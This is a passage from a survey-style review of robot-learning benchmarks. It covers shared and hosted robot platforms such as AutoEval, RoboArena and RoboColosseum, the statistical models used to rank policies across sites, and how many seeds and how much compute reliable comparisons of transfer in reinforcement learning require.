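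By 2022 the contest had turned to learning from stored data. *Real Robot Challenge 2022* (2023) describes a cluster of seven robots that could operate day and night. Each robot ran a self-test after every run and could move the object back to its starting position.

*Train Offline, Test Online* (Zhou, Dean and colleagues, 2023) also combines shared robots with a common data set. Five institutions contributed methods remotely for the first comparison. Everyone uses the same training data and hardware, which removes two of the main reasons why results from different laboratories disagree.

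AutoEval automates most of the work of hosting. It has three stations, each with a robot arm and a camera, and two are open to the public. A user chooses a task and gives the address of a server that runs the policy. The station sends camera images to the server and carries out the movements the server returns. Zhou, Atreya and colleagues gave six policies 50 attempts at each of five tasks, and compared the automatic results with those from tests run by people. The average Pearson correlation was 0.942 and the average rank violation was 0.015.

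### Resets and scoring

Resets take up much of the human effort in robot tests. According to Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, one evaluation of the OpenVLA policy and its rivals took more than 2,500 attempts and over 100 hours of human labour.

AutoEval replaces the person with two learned models. One is a classifier that uses the final image to classify the attempt as a success or failure. It is trained on about 1,000 labelled images, which take less than ten minutes to collect. The other is a reset policy, trained on about 100 demonstrations of putting the scene back in order. Another classifier checks the reset, and the system calls a person if repeated resets fail. In one 24-hour run, a station completed about 850 attempts and needed human help three times.

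The automation makes mistakes. In a close inspection of 50 attempts at one task, three went wrong because the reset failed and the classifier counted the attempt as a success. The reset policy also determines where the objects start, which is part of the task, so a host that retrains the policy may slightly change the task for every later entrant.

Human scorers can give partial credit. RoboDojo's scorers give it for completed steps, which helps when most policies almost never finish a task, whereas AutoEval reports only success or failure.

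### Other problems of sharing

Queues form because a physical robot can run only one policy at a time. AutoEval handles requests in order of arrival. At 850 attempts a day, a test of 100 attempts takes just under three hours. If 20 laboratories each submitted one on the same morning, the last would wait more than two days. The delay matters most during development, when researchers want to test small changes repeatedly. With a kit, they can do so immediately.

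Wear and heat change a robot while it works. Zhou, Atreya and colleagues ran the same policy nine times in a row, with 50 attempts per run. The results were stable for about eight hours and then got worse, a decline they attribute to overheating motors. They now pause the robot for 20 minutes every six hours. Without such pauses, a policy's score could depend on its place in the queue. A host with several robots also has to check that they remain equivalent, for example by regularly running one reference policy on all of them.

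Hosts have to protect their robots from bad policies, and these protections can affect the results. AutoEval confines the arm to a safe area and restarts failed motors. On RoboDojo, one policy moved the robot so erratically that people had to watch it closely or intervene. The 2021 Real Robot Challenge had a qualifying phase in simulation, according to *Dexterous Robotic Manipulation using Deep Reinforcement Learning and Knowledge Transfer* (2022). This is an easy way to limit demand for the real robots, but it could exclude a method that works only on the real robot, which is the kind of method hardware tests are meant to find.

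Shared hardware also requires money for space, repairs and staff, and Li and colleagues call it a significant long-term investment. A non-profit foundation maintains RoboDojo's leaderboard, and its rules exclude commercial funding to protect its neutrality. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *RoboColosseum* that this newer network hires up to 30 full-time operators and has pledged 10,000 free hours to academic laboratories and partners. Laboratories that use kits each pay for their own, which spreads the cost but also divides responsibility for quality among them.

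If a host closes, the old scores remain, but nobody can add new ones that are comparable. Kits are less vulnerable, although a manufacturer may stop selling the camera or the light box. RoboDojo reduces the risk by publishing the design of its stations and requiring entrants on its verified leaderboard to release their trained policies. Another group could then rebuild a station and test the old policies alongside new ones.

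### Learning on the target robot

Most of these platforms score policies that have already been trained. A transfer benchmark with an adaptation budget may also require the agent to learn by acting on the target robot, which takes far more robot time.

RCAN, a grasping system described by He and Xu, learned in simulation and succeeded in 70% of its first real grasps. After training on 5,000 real grasps it reached 91%, about as good as QT-Opt, which had learned from 580,000 real attempts. At AutoEval's rate of 850 attempts a day, testing a policy on 50 attempts takes about an hour and a half, while collecting 5,000 would take six days and collecting 580,000 would take nearly two years on one robot. Training the comparison system from scratch may therefore be the slowest part of measuring transfer, and repeating the training with different seeds multiplies the time.

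The table shows what the shared platforms allow.

| Platform | Arrangement | Data from the target robot | Learning by acting on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| REPLAB | Kit | 92,000 recorded grasp attempts | Yes, tested on a reaching task |
| ROBEL | Kit | Whatever the learner collects | Yes, its main purpose |
| VLA-REPLICA | Kit | 50 demonstrations per task | Not part of the test |
| Real Robot Challenge, 2020 | Hosted | Logs of submitted experiments | Yes |
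| Train Offline, Test Online | Hosted | Common stored data set | Not part of the test |
| AutoEval | Hosted | Recordings of the user's own tests | Only between submissions |
| RoboDojo | Kit and hosted | 100 demonstrations per task | Not part of the test |

*ROBEL* (2019) presents a robot hand and a four-legged robot built for reinforcement learning directly on hardware. The robots had completed over 14,000 hours of training, and the researchers reproduced their results at a second site. The TriFinger, a hosted robot, is also sturdy enough for this kind of training. *Benchmarking Structured Policies and Policy Optimization for Real-World Dexterous Object Manipulation* (2021) notes that learning algorithms can run directly on it even if they send random commands, as an untrained agent often does.

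The software of newer platforms is designed for policies that have finished learning. *XPolicyLab* (2026) describes the interface that connects policies to RoboDojo's robots. Its four core operations load the policy, give it an observation, request its next actions and clear its memory between attempts, but none of them delivers a reward. On AutoEval, a user could download the recordings of one test, train on them and submit the improved policy, but would have to rejoin the queue for every round.

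A host that wanted to measure learning could set a small budget, such as 500 attempts per run. At AutoEval's rate, five runs each of a transfer agent and a scratch learner would occupy one robot for about six days. That budget might be too small for the scratch learner to learn anything. Drift would also distort the learning curves, because an overheating motor can make an agent appear to stop improving. The host would have to alternate the two agents on the same robot so that both learned under similar conditions.

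Fixed demonstrations are cheaper and already allow a limited test of transfer. On VLA-REPLICA's original tasks, the best pretrained policy succeeded in 53% of attempts and the best policy trained from scratch in 21%, after learning from the same 500 demonstrations. The policies also differ in size and design, so pretraining may not account for the whole gap, and one pretrained policy, X-VLA, succeeded in only 13% of attempts. Tests on fixed data also don't measure whether earlier learning would help the robot collect better data of its own.

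## Comparing robot policies across many sites

Copied kits and centrally hosted robots give every laboratory the same tasks, but in practice they cover only a few tasks in a few rooms. Another approach lets each site use its own room and objects, and sometimes its own tasks. The organisers require only that the policies within one comparison face the same conditions. One site might test policies X and Y on a stiff drawer beside a window, while another tests Y and Z on a smooth drawer in a basement. Success rates from the two sites are not comparable, but each site's test shows which of its two policies did better, and a statistical model combines such results into one ranking.

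### RB2: pooling local rankings

*RB2* (Dasari, Wang and colleagues, 2022), an early attempt to compare robot policies across sites, argues that nobody can reproduce a robot set-up precisely, so absolute scores mean little outside the laboratory that measured them. Results from the same pouring experiment differed by about 20% between two laboratories, although both used the same model of arm.

A laboratory with a new method downloads the code of the leading existing methods, runs them all on its own robot, and submits a ranking. The Plackett-Luce model then combines the rankings from different laboratories. It gives each method a positive number, its worth, and the chance that a method comes first is its worth divided by the total for all the methods compared. With worths of 6, 3 and 1, the strongest method comes first 60% of the time. When it does, the method with worth 3 comes second 75%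 of the time. Because these chances depend only on the worths of the methods being compared, a laboratory can submit a ranking of only some of the methods. A new method joins the global ranking only after another group has run it, so replication is part of the design.

The benchmark began with four tasks (pouring, scooping, unzipping a lunch bag and inserting a block) and five learning methods. The simplest method, which observes the scene only once, before carrying out a whole movement learned from demonstrations, came first or joint first on every task in both laboratories. The one method based on reinforcement learning from stored data came last every time and never completed a task.

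The order in between varied more. For unzipping, one laboratory ranked the four imitation methods from first to fourth, while a second found no significant difference between them. The published global ranking puts one of these methods fourth, though it came second in the first laboratory and joint first in the second. No sensible way of combining the two rankings would place it fourth, so the global ranking was presumably calculated from merged scores, which the design was meant to avoid.

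RB2 compares learning methods rather than finished policies, so every laboratory has to retrain everything. The four tasks require 384 demonstrations, and the standard vision component needs another 1,200 labelled images. This is a lot of work, and RB2's published results cover only two laboratories. But a transfer benchmark needs retraining on site, because it lets the laboratory train a transfer agent and a scratch learner on the same robot. Dasari and colleagues planned separate tracks for pretrained policies that continue with reinforcement learning and for policies that learn actively from scratch. Together these tracks would have come close to a transfer benchmark, but the initial version covered only learning from stored data.

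### RoboArena: blind pairs on freely chosen tasks

Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, avoided retraining by comparing finished policies. They used seven that had learned from DROID, a large set of recordings from one type of robot station, and that could work in new rooms without further training. Seven academic institutions with such stations took part. Each comparison has four steps:

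1. An evaluator asks a central server for two policies. The server draws them at random and gives only their network addresses, so the evaluator doesn't know which policies they are.
2. The evaluator arranges a scene and writes an instruction, such as "put the cup in the basket".
3. The robot runs both policies, one after the other, from closely matched starting conditions.
4. The evaluator gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, chooses the better one and explains the choice.

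The preference can capture differences that the scores miss. The preference and the scores disagreed in 11% of comparisons, often because both policies had made equal progress but one had moved more decisively.

The Bradley-Terry model turns preferences into a ranking. It gives each policy an ability θ and sets

P(A beats B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

If policy A beats policy B in three of every four comparisons, the odds are 3 to 1, so A's ability is ln 3 ≈ 1.1 above B's. If B also beats C three times in four, A is 2.2 above C, and the model predicts that A would beat C 90% of the time, even if no site has compared them. This is how the model links sites that tested different pairs. It assumes that one number is enough to describe a policy, so the prediction will fail if C is good at exactly what A does badly.

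The basic model ignores the task, although two policies are hard to tell apart when a task is far too easy or far too hard for both. Atreya and colleagues therefore extended it:

P(A beats B) = Σ_t ν_t × σ(θ_A + ψ_A,t − τ_t) × [1 − σ(θ_B + ψ_B,t − τ_t)]

Here t indexes hidden task categories. Category t makes up a share ν_t of all tasks and has difficulty τ_t, and ψ allows a policy to be unusually good or bad at it. Each term is the chance that A solves the task and B does not. Suppose A has an ability of 1, B has an ability of 0, and neither is unusually good or bad at any category. On a task of difficulty 0, A alone succeeds 37% of the time and B alone 13%. On a task of difficulty 4, these figures fall to 5% and 2%, and the two policies get the same result in the other 94% of comparisons.

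The model infers the categories from the preferences alone. With the default of 60 categories, it estimates 420 values of ψ from 612 comparisons. A penalty on large values keeps the estimates stable, but any single estimate can't have much evidence behind it.

### Is free choice of tasks better than a fixed set?

To check their rankings, Atreya and colleagues had evaluators run the other five policies on each task, giving 612 × 7 = 4,284 rollouts. They ranked the policies by average progress and used this ranking as the reference. Rankings from the pairwise comparisons matched it much better than those from a conventional evaluation with 17 fixed tasks and 44 episodes per policy. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good match.

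The test favours RoboArena because its comparisons and the reference use the same 612 tasks, and the 1,224 rollouts in the comparisons make up 29% of the reference data. The fixed evaluation used 17 other tasks in a narrower set of places. A reference made from thousands of rollouts on tasks like those 17 would probably have favoured the fixed evaluation. The result does support the weaker claim that sampling tasks that people in seven institutions think of predicts average performance over such tasks better than testing on 17 others. Predicting that average is a sensible aim for a policy that is supposed to work anywhere. A stricter test would compute the ranking from some institutions' data and the reference from the rest.

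The policies were also too similar for 44 episodes each to rank them reliably. If progress scores have a standard deviation of 40 points, the average of 44 episodes has a standard error of 6 points. In a later analysis, *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026), the best five policies were about that far apart. The table gives average progress for the seven policies in that paper's data and their ranking by the leaderboard's method (a Bradley-Terry model that allows ties) at two sample sizes. Policies whose names begin with PG are built on PaliGemma, a model for images and text.

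| Policy | Average progress | Rank, 2,450 rollouts | Rank, 5,106 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 46% | 1 | 1 |
| PG-FAST | 43% | 5 | 4 |
| PG-FAST-Spec | 43% | 4 | 5 |
| PG-FSQ | 42% | 2 | 3 |
| PG-Diff | 40% | 3 | 2 |
| π0 | 35% | 6 | 6 |
| PG-Bin | 5% | 7 | 7 |

Four policies changed rank as data accumulated. AnyRank tests every pair of policies and leaves them tied until the evidence separates them, which keeps the chance of any wrong claim in the whole ranking below 10%. On all 5,106 rollouts, it separates only three levels: five policies tied at the top, then π0, then PG-Bin.

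Among four of these policies, the leaderboard's method ranked PG-Diff above π0-FAST. Badithela and colleagues count this as an error because π0-FAST made more progress on average, according to AnyRank. That is slightly harsh, since the leaderboard uses preferences rather than progress, and evaluators may have preferred PG-Diff's movements. However, two versions of the model that account for the task put π0-FAST ahead, and one of them uses only preferences.

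### RoboColosseum and the Rasch model

RoboColosseum, the staffed network from the previous section, applies the idea on a larger scale. Between 17 September and 28 October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues ran 5,699 blind comparisons at 124 sites, including offices, homes, food courts and factories. The robots were a cheap small arm (SO-101), a Franka arm, a two-armed robot (YAM) and a walking humanoid (Unitree G1). The comparisons belong to the benchmark's Open Track, which allows no training on the test task and covers five vision-language-action policies and three general AI models that control the robot through tool calls.

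The ranking uses the Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, where it estimates pupils' ability and questions' difficulty from right and wrong answers. If policy p has ability θ_p and task t has difficulty β_t, then

P(p succeeds at t) = σ(θ_p − β_t)

The Rasch model is closely related to Bradley-Terry. When exactly one policy succeeds, the task's difficulty cancels out and the odds that it was A are e^(θ_A − θ_B), as in Bradley-Terry. This is why, in the earlier example, A alone succeeded about 2.7 times as often as B alone on both the easy task and the hard one. The Rasch model also distinguishes comparisons in which both policies succeed from those in which both fail, which helps estimate how hard the task was.

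Each comparison used a different task, so there are only two outcomes for estimating each task's difficulty. The model therefore starts from a human difficulty rating between 1 and 10. It requires tasks with higher ratings to be harder on average, but the outcomes can shift the estimate for a particular task.

Low success rates limit how much evaluators can learn from each comparison. When tasks were sorted into six kinds of manipulation, no system succeeded in more than 13% of attempts at any kind. If one policy succeeds 13% of the time and another 6%, independently, exactly one of them will succeed in about 17% of comparisons. The rest give no direct evidence of which is better. More ambitious tasks make this worse, because the success rate was 31% on tasks rated 1 to 4 but 0.4% on tasks rated 9 or 10.

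A more basic problem is that the Rasch model assumes a better policy is better at every task. RoboColosseum's own results after fine-tuning contradict this. With the Franka arm, LingBot-VLA v2 opened a drawer in all 25 trials and never put a marker in a holder, while MolmoAct2 never opened the drawer and placed the marker in 22 of 25. RoboArena's extended model can represent this pattern, but the Rasch model gives each policy a single ability, which is then an average over whichever tasks the evaluators chose.

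The general AI models had no robot-specific training for the test, yet they made more progress than the specialised policies in 394 of 901 comparisons and less in 265. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were ahead by 12 and 11 percentage points, while Grok 4.7 was 7.5 points behind. Something the models learned in general training evidently transfers to moving a robot arm, though nobody can say what the source tasks were.

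### The same 100 demonstrations for every policy

RoboColosseum's Fine-tune Track gives up some variety for more control. It has five fixed tasks for each robot, 20 in all. Each of the five vision-language-action policies starts from its general pretrained version, trains on an adaptation budget of 100 demonstrations of a task, the same ones for every policy, and then gets 25 trials.

With 25 trials, a success rate of 50% has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/25) = 0.10, or 10 percentage points. The difference between two such rates has a standard error of 14 points, so a gap of 20 points on one task could easily be luck. Averages over a robot's five tasks are more precise. On the small arm, GR00T N1.7 averaged 82% and π0.5 averaged 78%, each with a standard error of over 3 points, so their order is uncertain. On the Franka arm, π0.5 clearly beat MolmoAct2, by 84% to 54%.

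The printed errors can still be too small. They are zero wherever a policy succeeded in all 25 trials, but a policy with a true success rate of 90% would do that about 7% of the time. They also account only for variation between trials, although fine-tuning again with a different seed might produce a noticeably different policy.

Each policy gets the same amount of data but is trained with its developers' own recipe. This is reasonable for measuring how well the whole package adapts, but the choice of recipe can greatly affect the result. In an earlier attempt with GR00T, Nguyen and colleagues trained only the part that generates movements, with too few updates, and the policy produced the same output whatever the input. They noticed and changed the settings, but a less careful evaluator could have published a very poor score for GR00T from the same 100 demonstrations.

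### Rankings across robot bodies

The table ranks the policies on each robot by average progress after fine-tuning, with success rates in brackets.

| Policy | SO-101 | Franka | YAM | G1 humanoid | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 2 (78%) | 1 (84%) | 1 (94%) | 4 (0%) | 8 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 1 (82%) | 4 (42%) | 4 (20%) | 2 (0%) | 11 |
| MolmoAct2 | 3 (59%) | 2 (54%) | 3 (50%) | 3 (0%) | 11 |
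| LingBot-VLA v2 | 5 (37%) | 3 (41%) | 5 (30%) | 1 (0%) | 14 |
| G0.5 | 4 (40%) | 5 (16%) | 2 (75%) | 5 (0%) | 16 |

Kendall's W measures how far several rankings agree. If all four robots gave the same order, the sums of ranks would be 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20. If the rankings cancelled out completely, every sum would be 12. W adds up the squared distances of the actual sums from 12 and divides by the total for perfect agreement:

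W = (16 + 1 + 1 + 4 + 16)/160 = 0.24

Four rankings drawn at random have an average W of 0.25, so these results give no evidence that a policy's rank on one robot predicts its rank on another, although Nguyen and colleagues describe them as weak agreement.

The humanoid accounts for much of the disagreement. No policy completed any of the humanoid's five tasks in 625 trials, and average progress ranged only from 13% to 23%. For three of the tasks, "walk forward" is one of five criteria, so a robot that walks to the table and does nothing else gets 20%. Without the humanoid, W rises to a more encouraging 0.51, but three random rankings of five policies average 0.33 and would reach 0.51 roughly one time in five.

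The tasks and locations also change along with the robot's body, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge, and so does GR00T's training. The researchers kept its vision and language components fixed for the small arm, where it ranked first, but trained the whole model for the other robots.

These comparisons don't test whether a skill transfers from one robot to another. Each robot has its own trained version of every policy, and the robots take commands of different sizes: 6 numbers for the small arm, 8 for the Franka and 14 for the two-armed robot. Stulp and colleagues describe three common ways to handle these differences. A policy can output gripper positions, which a model of the robot converts into joint angles. It can have a separate output module for each robot, or it can take a description of the robot as an input. Stulp and colleagues find evidence that training on several robots together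 improves performance on those robots, but little evidence that a policy can work on a new robot without further training. Using a standard platform, as RoboArena does, avoids the problem of transfer between robots without solving it.

A direct test of transfer would train one of two copies of a policy on the Franka arm, then fine-tune both on the same 100 demonstrations from the two-armed robot. The difference in their performance would be the gain from training on the Franka arm. RoboColosseum has the robots and the data for this experiment, but its published results don't include it.

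### Zero-shot rankings and rankings after fine-tuning

Rankings in the Open Track, where policies get no training on the task, did not predict rankings after fine-tuning. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was −0.20 on the small arm, −0.40 on the Franka and 0.20 on the two-armed robot. Of 30 pairs of policies across the three robots, 13 kept their order, compared with the 15 expected by chance. Among the five policies on the Franka, π0.5 rose from fifth to first and G0.5 fell from second to fifth.

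Working immediately and adapting quickly may well be different abilities, as the jumpstart and time to threshold would suggest, but the experiment can't establish this because the two tracks used different tasks and different measures. They also started from different versions of the policies. Only the Open Track versions had already trained on a large data set for the robot in question. Either way, a zero-shot leaderboard is a poor guide for someone who intends to fine-tune.

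### Fewer trials through better choice of pairs

Robot time is wasted on comparing policies whose order is already clear. RoboColosseum therefore favours pairs for which one more comparison would reduce the uncertainty most. The chance of choosing a pair is proportional to

√(V/n) − √(V/(n + 1))

where V is the estimated variance for that pair and n is the number of comparisons so far. For equal variances, a pair with 4 comparisons is about 100 times as likely to come up as a pair with 100.

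In repeated simulated runs on the collected data, this rule needed 400 to 500 comparisons to put about 90% of the pairs of systems in the same order as the full data set did. Choosing pairs uniformly took about 1,000. The last few pairs take many more comparisons to order, since random subsets of the data needed about 4,755 to reach 95%. AnyRank also directs trials towards undecided pairs. At best, it needed about half as many trials as a standard method with the same protection against errors, though the reduction was often much smaller.

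These savings describe how quickly a ranking stabilises, but a stable ranking may still hold only for the sites involved. Nguyen and colleagues checked this by repeatedly splitting the sites into two groups and ranking the systems separately in each, a stricter kind of test that RoboArena lacked. The groups agreed on about 85% of pairs for the Franka and the two-armed robot, but on only 59% for the small arm, not much better than the 50% expected by chance. So the method can produce rankings that hold at other sites, but it did not reliably do so for every robot, even with more than 5,000 comparisons in total.

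### Who runs the trials

In RoboArena, an evaluator who runs one comparison earns a credit for one comparison of their own policy elsewhere in the network. This takes about as much work as testing in their own lab, but the policy gets tested in many more places. Several institutions also donate evaluations for researchers who have no robot. Before a new policy joins the pool, a trained evaluator tries it on a few tasks and stands ready to stop it.

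Nguyen and colleagues think networks of students and volunteers are hard to sustain, because work on the robots competes with the participants' own research. Their paid operators carried out about 280 Open Track attempts a day, a third as many as one automated AutoEval station. But the operators had to set up a new task for every pair of attempts, while the station repeats one task.

Paying operators puts more of the work under one organisation, whereas RoboArena's evaluators belonged to seven. Some of RoboArena's organisers had also helped to build π0-FAST, its strongest policy, and some of RoboColosseum's had helped to build MolmoAct2, which led the vision-language-action policies in all six kinds of manipulation in the Open Track. Blind trials make it difficult to favour a policy during testing, but they do not prevent favouritism in earlier decisions, such as using MolmoAct2's own data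 sets to prepare every specialised policy for the small arm and the two-armed robot.

### What the rankings leave out

A ranking does not show why a policy failed. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, point out that when a gripper closes on nothing, the robot may have had an outdated estimate of the object's position, chosen an unsuitable grasp or moved too late. The computer that runs the policy can also affect the result. They cite tests in which OpenVLA's success rate fell from 71% to 58% after engineers stored its weights at lower precision. OpenVLA's developers blamed the drop on slower responses.

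Partial scores help narrow down why a policy fails. When the Franka had to close a laptop, G0.5 touched the lid and began to lower it in all 25 trials but got it halfway down only once. MolmoAct2 got the lid almost closed in 24 trials and fully closed it in 7 of them. The two policies have different weaknesses, but finding the causes would require changing one thing at a time, such as the camera angle or the stiffness of the hinge. Atreya and colleagues say that free choice of tasks makes such experiments difficult, and they recommend smaller controlled studies alongside RoboArena.

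The rankings also don't measure how much a policy gained from earlier learning, because neither evaluation network includes a policy trained from scratch. When π0.5 succeeds in 84% of trials after 100 demonstrations, the same model without pretraining might have managed 10% or 70%. Adding that comparison to the Fine-tune Track would be straightforward, since the demonstrations are public and the tasks are fixed. It would be much harder in the Open Track, where an untrained model would fail and nobody has specified which tasks count as new. Stulp and colleagues praise RoboArena for removing the need to define tasks and domains, but they also want transfer benchmarks to specify source and target tasks, which an evaluation network cannot do if it leaves the choice of tasks completely open.

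The policies in the Fine-tune Track adapt by imitating human demonstrations, with no reward or trial and error on the target task, so the results are evidence about how pretraining helps a robot learn by imitation. A policy improved through reinforcement learning before submission could enter either network, and Stulp and colleagues note that developers increasingly train vision-language-action policies this way. The networks would score the finished policy but would not record how much practice it needed or whether earlier tasks had shortened that practice.

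## The cost of interacting with environments

Trials on real robots take many hours of human work. Simulated environments need no operators, but every step still takes computing time, and a benchmark uses a great many steps. The cost of a comparison is roughly the product of five numbers:

cost = tasks × methods × seeds × steps per run × cost per step

Training one method on 57 Atari games, with five seeds and 200 million frames per run, takes 57 billion frames, or about 30 years of play at the console's 60 frames a second. Adding a second method doubles that total. At 10,000 frames a second, which is optimistic for a single graphics processor, training one method takes about 66 days. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) cites more than 1,000 graphics-processor days for five runs on over 50 games, which for 57 games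 means at most about 660 frames a second per processor.

### Why transfer multiplies the cost

A transfer benchmark also has to cover different source tasks, and to test each pair of tasks in both directions, because practice on cupboard doors may help with drawers more than the reverse. Ten tasks therefore give 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs. With five seeds, these require 450 transfer runs, plus 50 runs from scratch, which can also supply the trained source agents. In general, n tasks with k seeds require n²k runs, compared with nk for an ordinary benchmark. With five seeds, all 57 Atari games would require 16,245 runs, which would take just over ten years at 10,000 frames a second.

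A short adaptation budget greatly reduces the number of frames needed. If agents get only 10 million frames on the target, the 450 transfer runs use 4.5 billion frames and the 50 source runs use 10 billion. The first 10 million frames of each source run then serve as the learning curve for the agent trained from scratch. The HumanoidBench experiment described earlier covered all 56 ordered pairs of eight tasks in this way, and its 560 target runs took only 280 million steps in total.

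Testing only one direction of transfer for each pair of tasks would halve the number of transfer runs, but results from Atari games suggest that this would lose information. Tyo and Lipton (2020), in *How Transferable are the Representations Learned by Deep Q Agents?*, trained Rainbow agents on Berzerk, Krull and River Raid. They copied the first two or four of an agent's five network layers into a new agent, then trained it on one of the three games with the copied layers either frozen or still learning. New agents with two layers from a Berzerk agent did better on Krull than agents trained from scratch, but layers from a Krull agent didn't help on Berzerk. On River Raid, training from scratch beat every kind of transfer, even when the copied layers came from a River Raid agent.

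Tyo and Lipton used three runs per setting and call their results preliminary, so some of these differences may be noise. Even with so few runs, the study took 111 trials and more than 35 days. To keep it feasible, they chose games partly by how quickly Rainbow reaches high scores on them. That was sensible, but transfer can save less training time on games that an agent learns quickly from scratch.

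### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose two methods' scores vary from run to run with the same standard deviation σ, and their true averages differ by Δ. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the usual 5% level, each method needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/Δ²

runs, where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. If Δ is half of σ, this gives 63 runs per method. A difference of one standard deviation needs 16 runs and a difference of a quarter needs about 250, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. Simulations in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) gave similar answers: more than 50 runs for half a standard deviation and close to 20 for a whole one.

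With 63 seeds instead of five, the Atari example grows from 66 days to more than two years. If only the average over ten equally noisy tasks matters, seven seeds per task give about the same precision as 63 on a single task. But averaging over other pairs doesn't make it any clearer whether training on Berzerk helps with Krull in particular.

Comparing algorithms with five seeds each can show a difference where none exists or miss a real one. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) compared two sets of five runs of the same algorithm on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, and found a statistically significant difference. They then compared two variants of that algorithm, with average returns of 3,523 and 4,905. The difference was not significant with five runs each, and they calculated that such a test would miss a true difference of that size about half the time.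 With ten runs each, the difference was clear.

Published rankings can also be unreliable when they are based on few runs. Agarwal and colleagues re-examined Atari 100k, a shortened benchmark of 26 games on which most papers had reported three or five runs per game. They ran five algorithms 100 times each and repeatedly drew smaller samples from the results. The median score across games, which is the usual summary, varied so much between samples that a reliable estimate would take 50 to 100 runs. Their results suggest that the algorithm DER may be better than OTR, although the published figures put OTR ahead.

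Part of the remedy requires no extra interaction with the environment. Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores and needs fewer runs than the median for the same precision. They also ask researchers to publish a range of plausible values with every score.

Some comparisons need far more runs. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 classic problems, and used the results to simulate evaluations of different sizes. When every problem counted equally, standard confidence intervals were reliable only with more than about 100 seeds. When the problems were weighted so that no algorithm could win through a favourable choice of problems, identifying the best algorithm could take 1,000 seeds or more. Influential papers have often used one to five seeds,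 and Jordan and colleagues estimate that reliable intervals would take at least 20 to 50 times as much computation.

Averages can also hide failed runs. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) ran PPO and SAC 100 times each on 59 simulated control tasks, for a total of about 65 billion steps. Only about 32% of the score distributions were consistent with a bell curve. On a pendulum swing-up task, 30% of PPO runs failed, so a laboratory using five seeds would have a 17% chance of seeing no failures. A transfer method that prevented such failures could be very valuable to a robot's owner, but results from five seeds would be weak evidence that it did so.

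The number of seeds needed also depends on what researchers measure. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, trained two kinds of agent with 30 seeds each on a small grid task, then replayed the saved agents to separate luck in training from luck in testing. About ten seeds, shared by both agents, were enough to detect a 10-point gap in final success. A yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent had acquired the task needed about 100 seeds, because 76% of its variation came from randomness in the test episodes. Time to threshold, a common measure of transfer, may well have the same weakness, because it depends on when a noisy curve crosses a set level. Running more test episodes reduces this noise and takes less time than training more agents. Re-evaluating a run took about a minute, while training one took five or six.

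### Fewer games and shorter runs

Atari-5 replaces the full collection with five games, which cuts the interaction needed for an ordinary comparison by a factor of 11 and the number of ordered pairs of games for transfer from 3,192 to 20. But the ranking of DQN and Rainbow can change with the choice of games, as described earlier, and games that represent the collection well for agents trained from scratch may not do so for transfer.

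In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) shortened benchmarks for language-model agents by keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved, which removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. Rankings stayed close to those from the full benchmarks, but predictions of the actual scores became much less accurate when the software around the model changed. The gain from transfer is a difference between scores, so a reduced benchmark could identify the best method and still give a wrong estimate of how much its earlier training helped.

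Atari 100k instead limits each run to 100,000 steps (400,000 frames), one five-hundredth of the standard length. Running five seeds on each of its 26 games takes 52 million frames, less than a thousandth of the 57 billion in the full-length example. Even 100 seeds per game take only about a billion frames.

The drawback of Atari 100k is that it tests only the first two hours of play, which favours methods that start well, such as method A in the earlier worked example. Running the leading methods for longer can partly check for this. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* describes how BBF's developers trained this Atari 100k method past the limit to see whether it kept improving.

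### Faster simulators

Simulators that run on graphics processors reduce the average time per step. The platform game behind KAGE-Bench can run 65,536 copies at once on one processor and reach 33 million steps a second. At that rate, 57 billion steps would take 29 minutes. Training is much slower because the agent's network has to process the images and learn from them. Cherepanov and colleagues report about 52,000 steps a second for their full training program, at which the same 57 billion steps would take nearly 13 days. Simulation accounts for less than 1% of that time, so a faster simulator would barely shorten training.

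XLand-MiniGrid, the grid world in Reveron-Fonseca's study, can run on graphics processors too, but the study used a single copy on a laptop's main processor. The simpler agent completed 200,000 training steps in 4.7 minutes, or about 700 steps a second. A simulator's top speed is therefore a poor guide to how long an experiment will take unless researchers also report the hardware, the number of copies and the speed of the learner.

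Running thousands of copies of an environment also changes the learning problem. An agent playing 65,536 games at once gets a wide range of experience at every update, whereas a robot can gather experience only through its one body. Tanaka and Mahmood avoided parallel environments to stay closer to real-world conditions, although this made their 11,800 runs slower.

### Do cheap simulators steer research?

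Limits on time and computing affect which environments researchers choose and how long they train agents. Tyo and Lipton picked games partly for their speed, and *The Formalism-Implementation Gap* suggests that computing limits explain most of the variation in how long researchers train agents on Atari. Reveron-Fonseca observes that researchers often compare agents with and without memory in small, fast environments because a laptop can run them. In the survey of 270 transfer papers described earlier, 79 used a simple grid, though grids are also easy to program and analyse.

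It is harder to show that the cost of experiments has influenced the direction of the field as a whole. The best evidence would be a record of experiments that researchers abandoned as too expensive, but they rarely publish those. The risk still seems real, because grid squares and rigid blocks take less compute to simulate than towels or drawers full of loose cutlery. If most evidence about transfer comes from the tasks that are easier to simulate, researchers won't know which methods can reuse what a robot has learned about handling soft or shifting objects.

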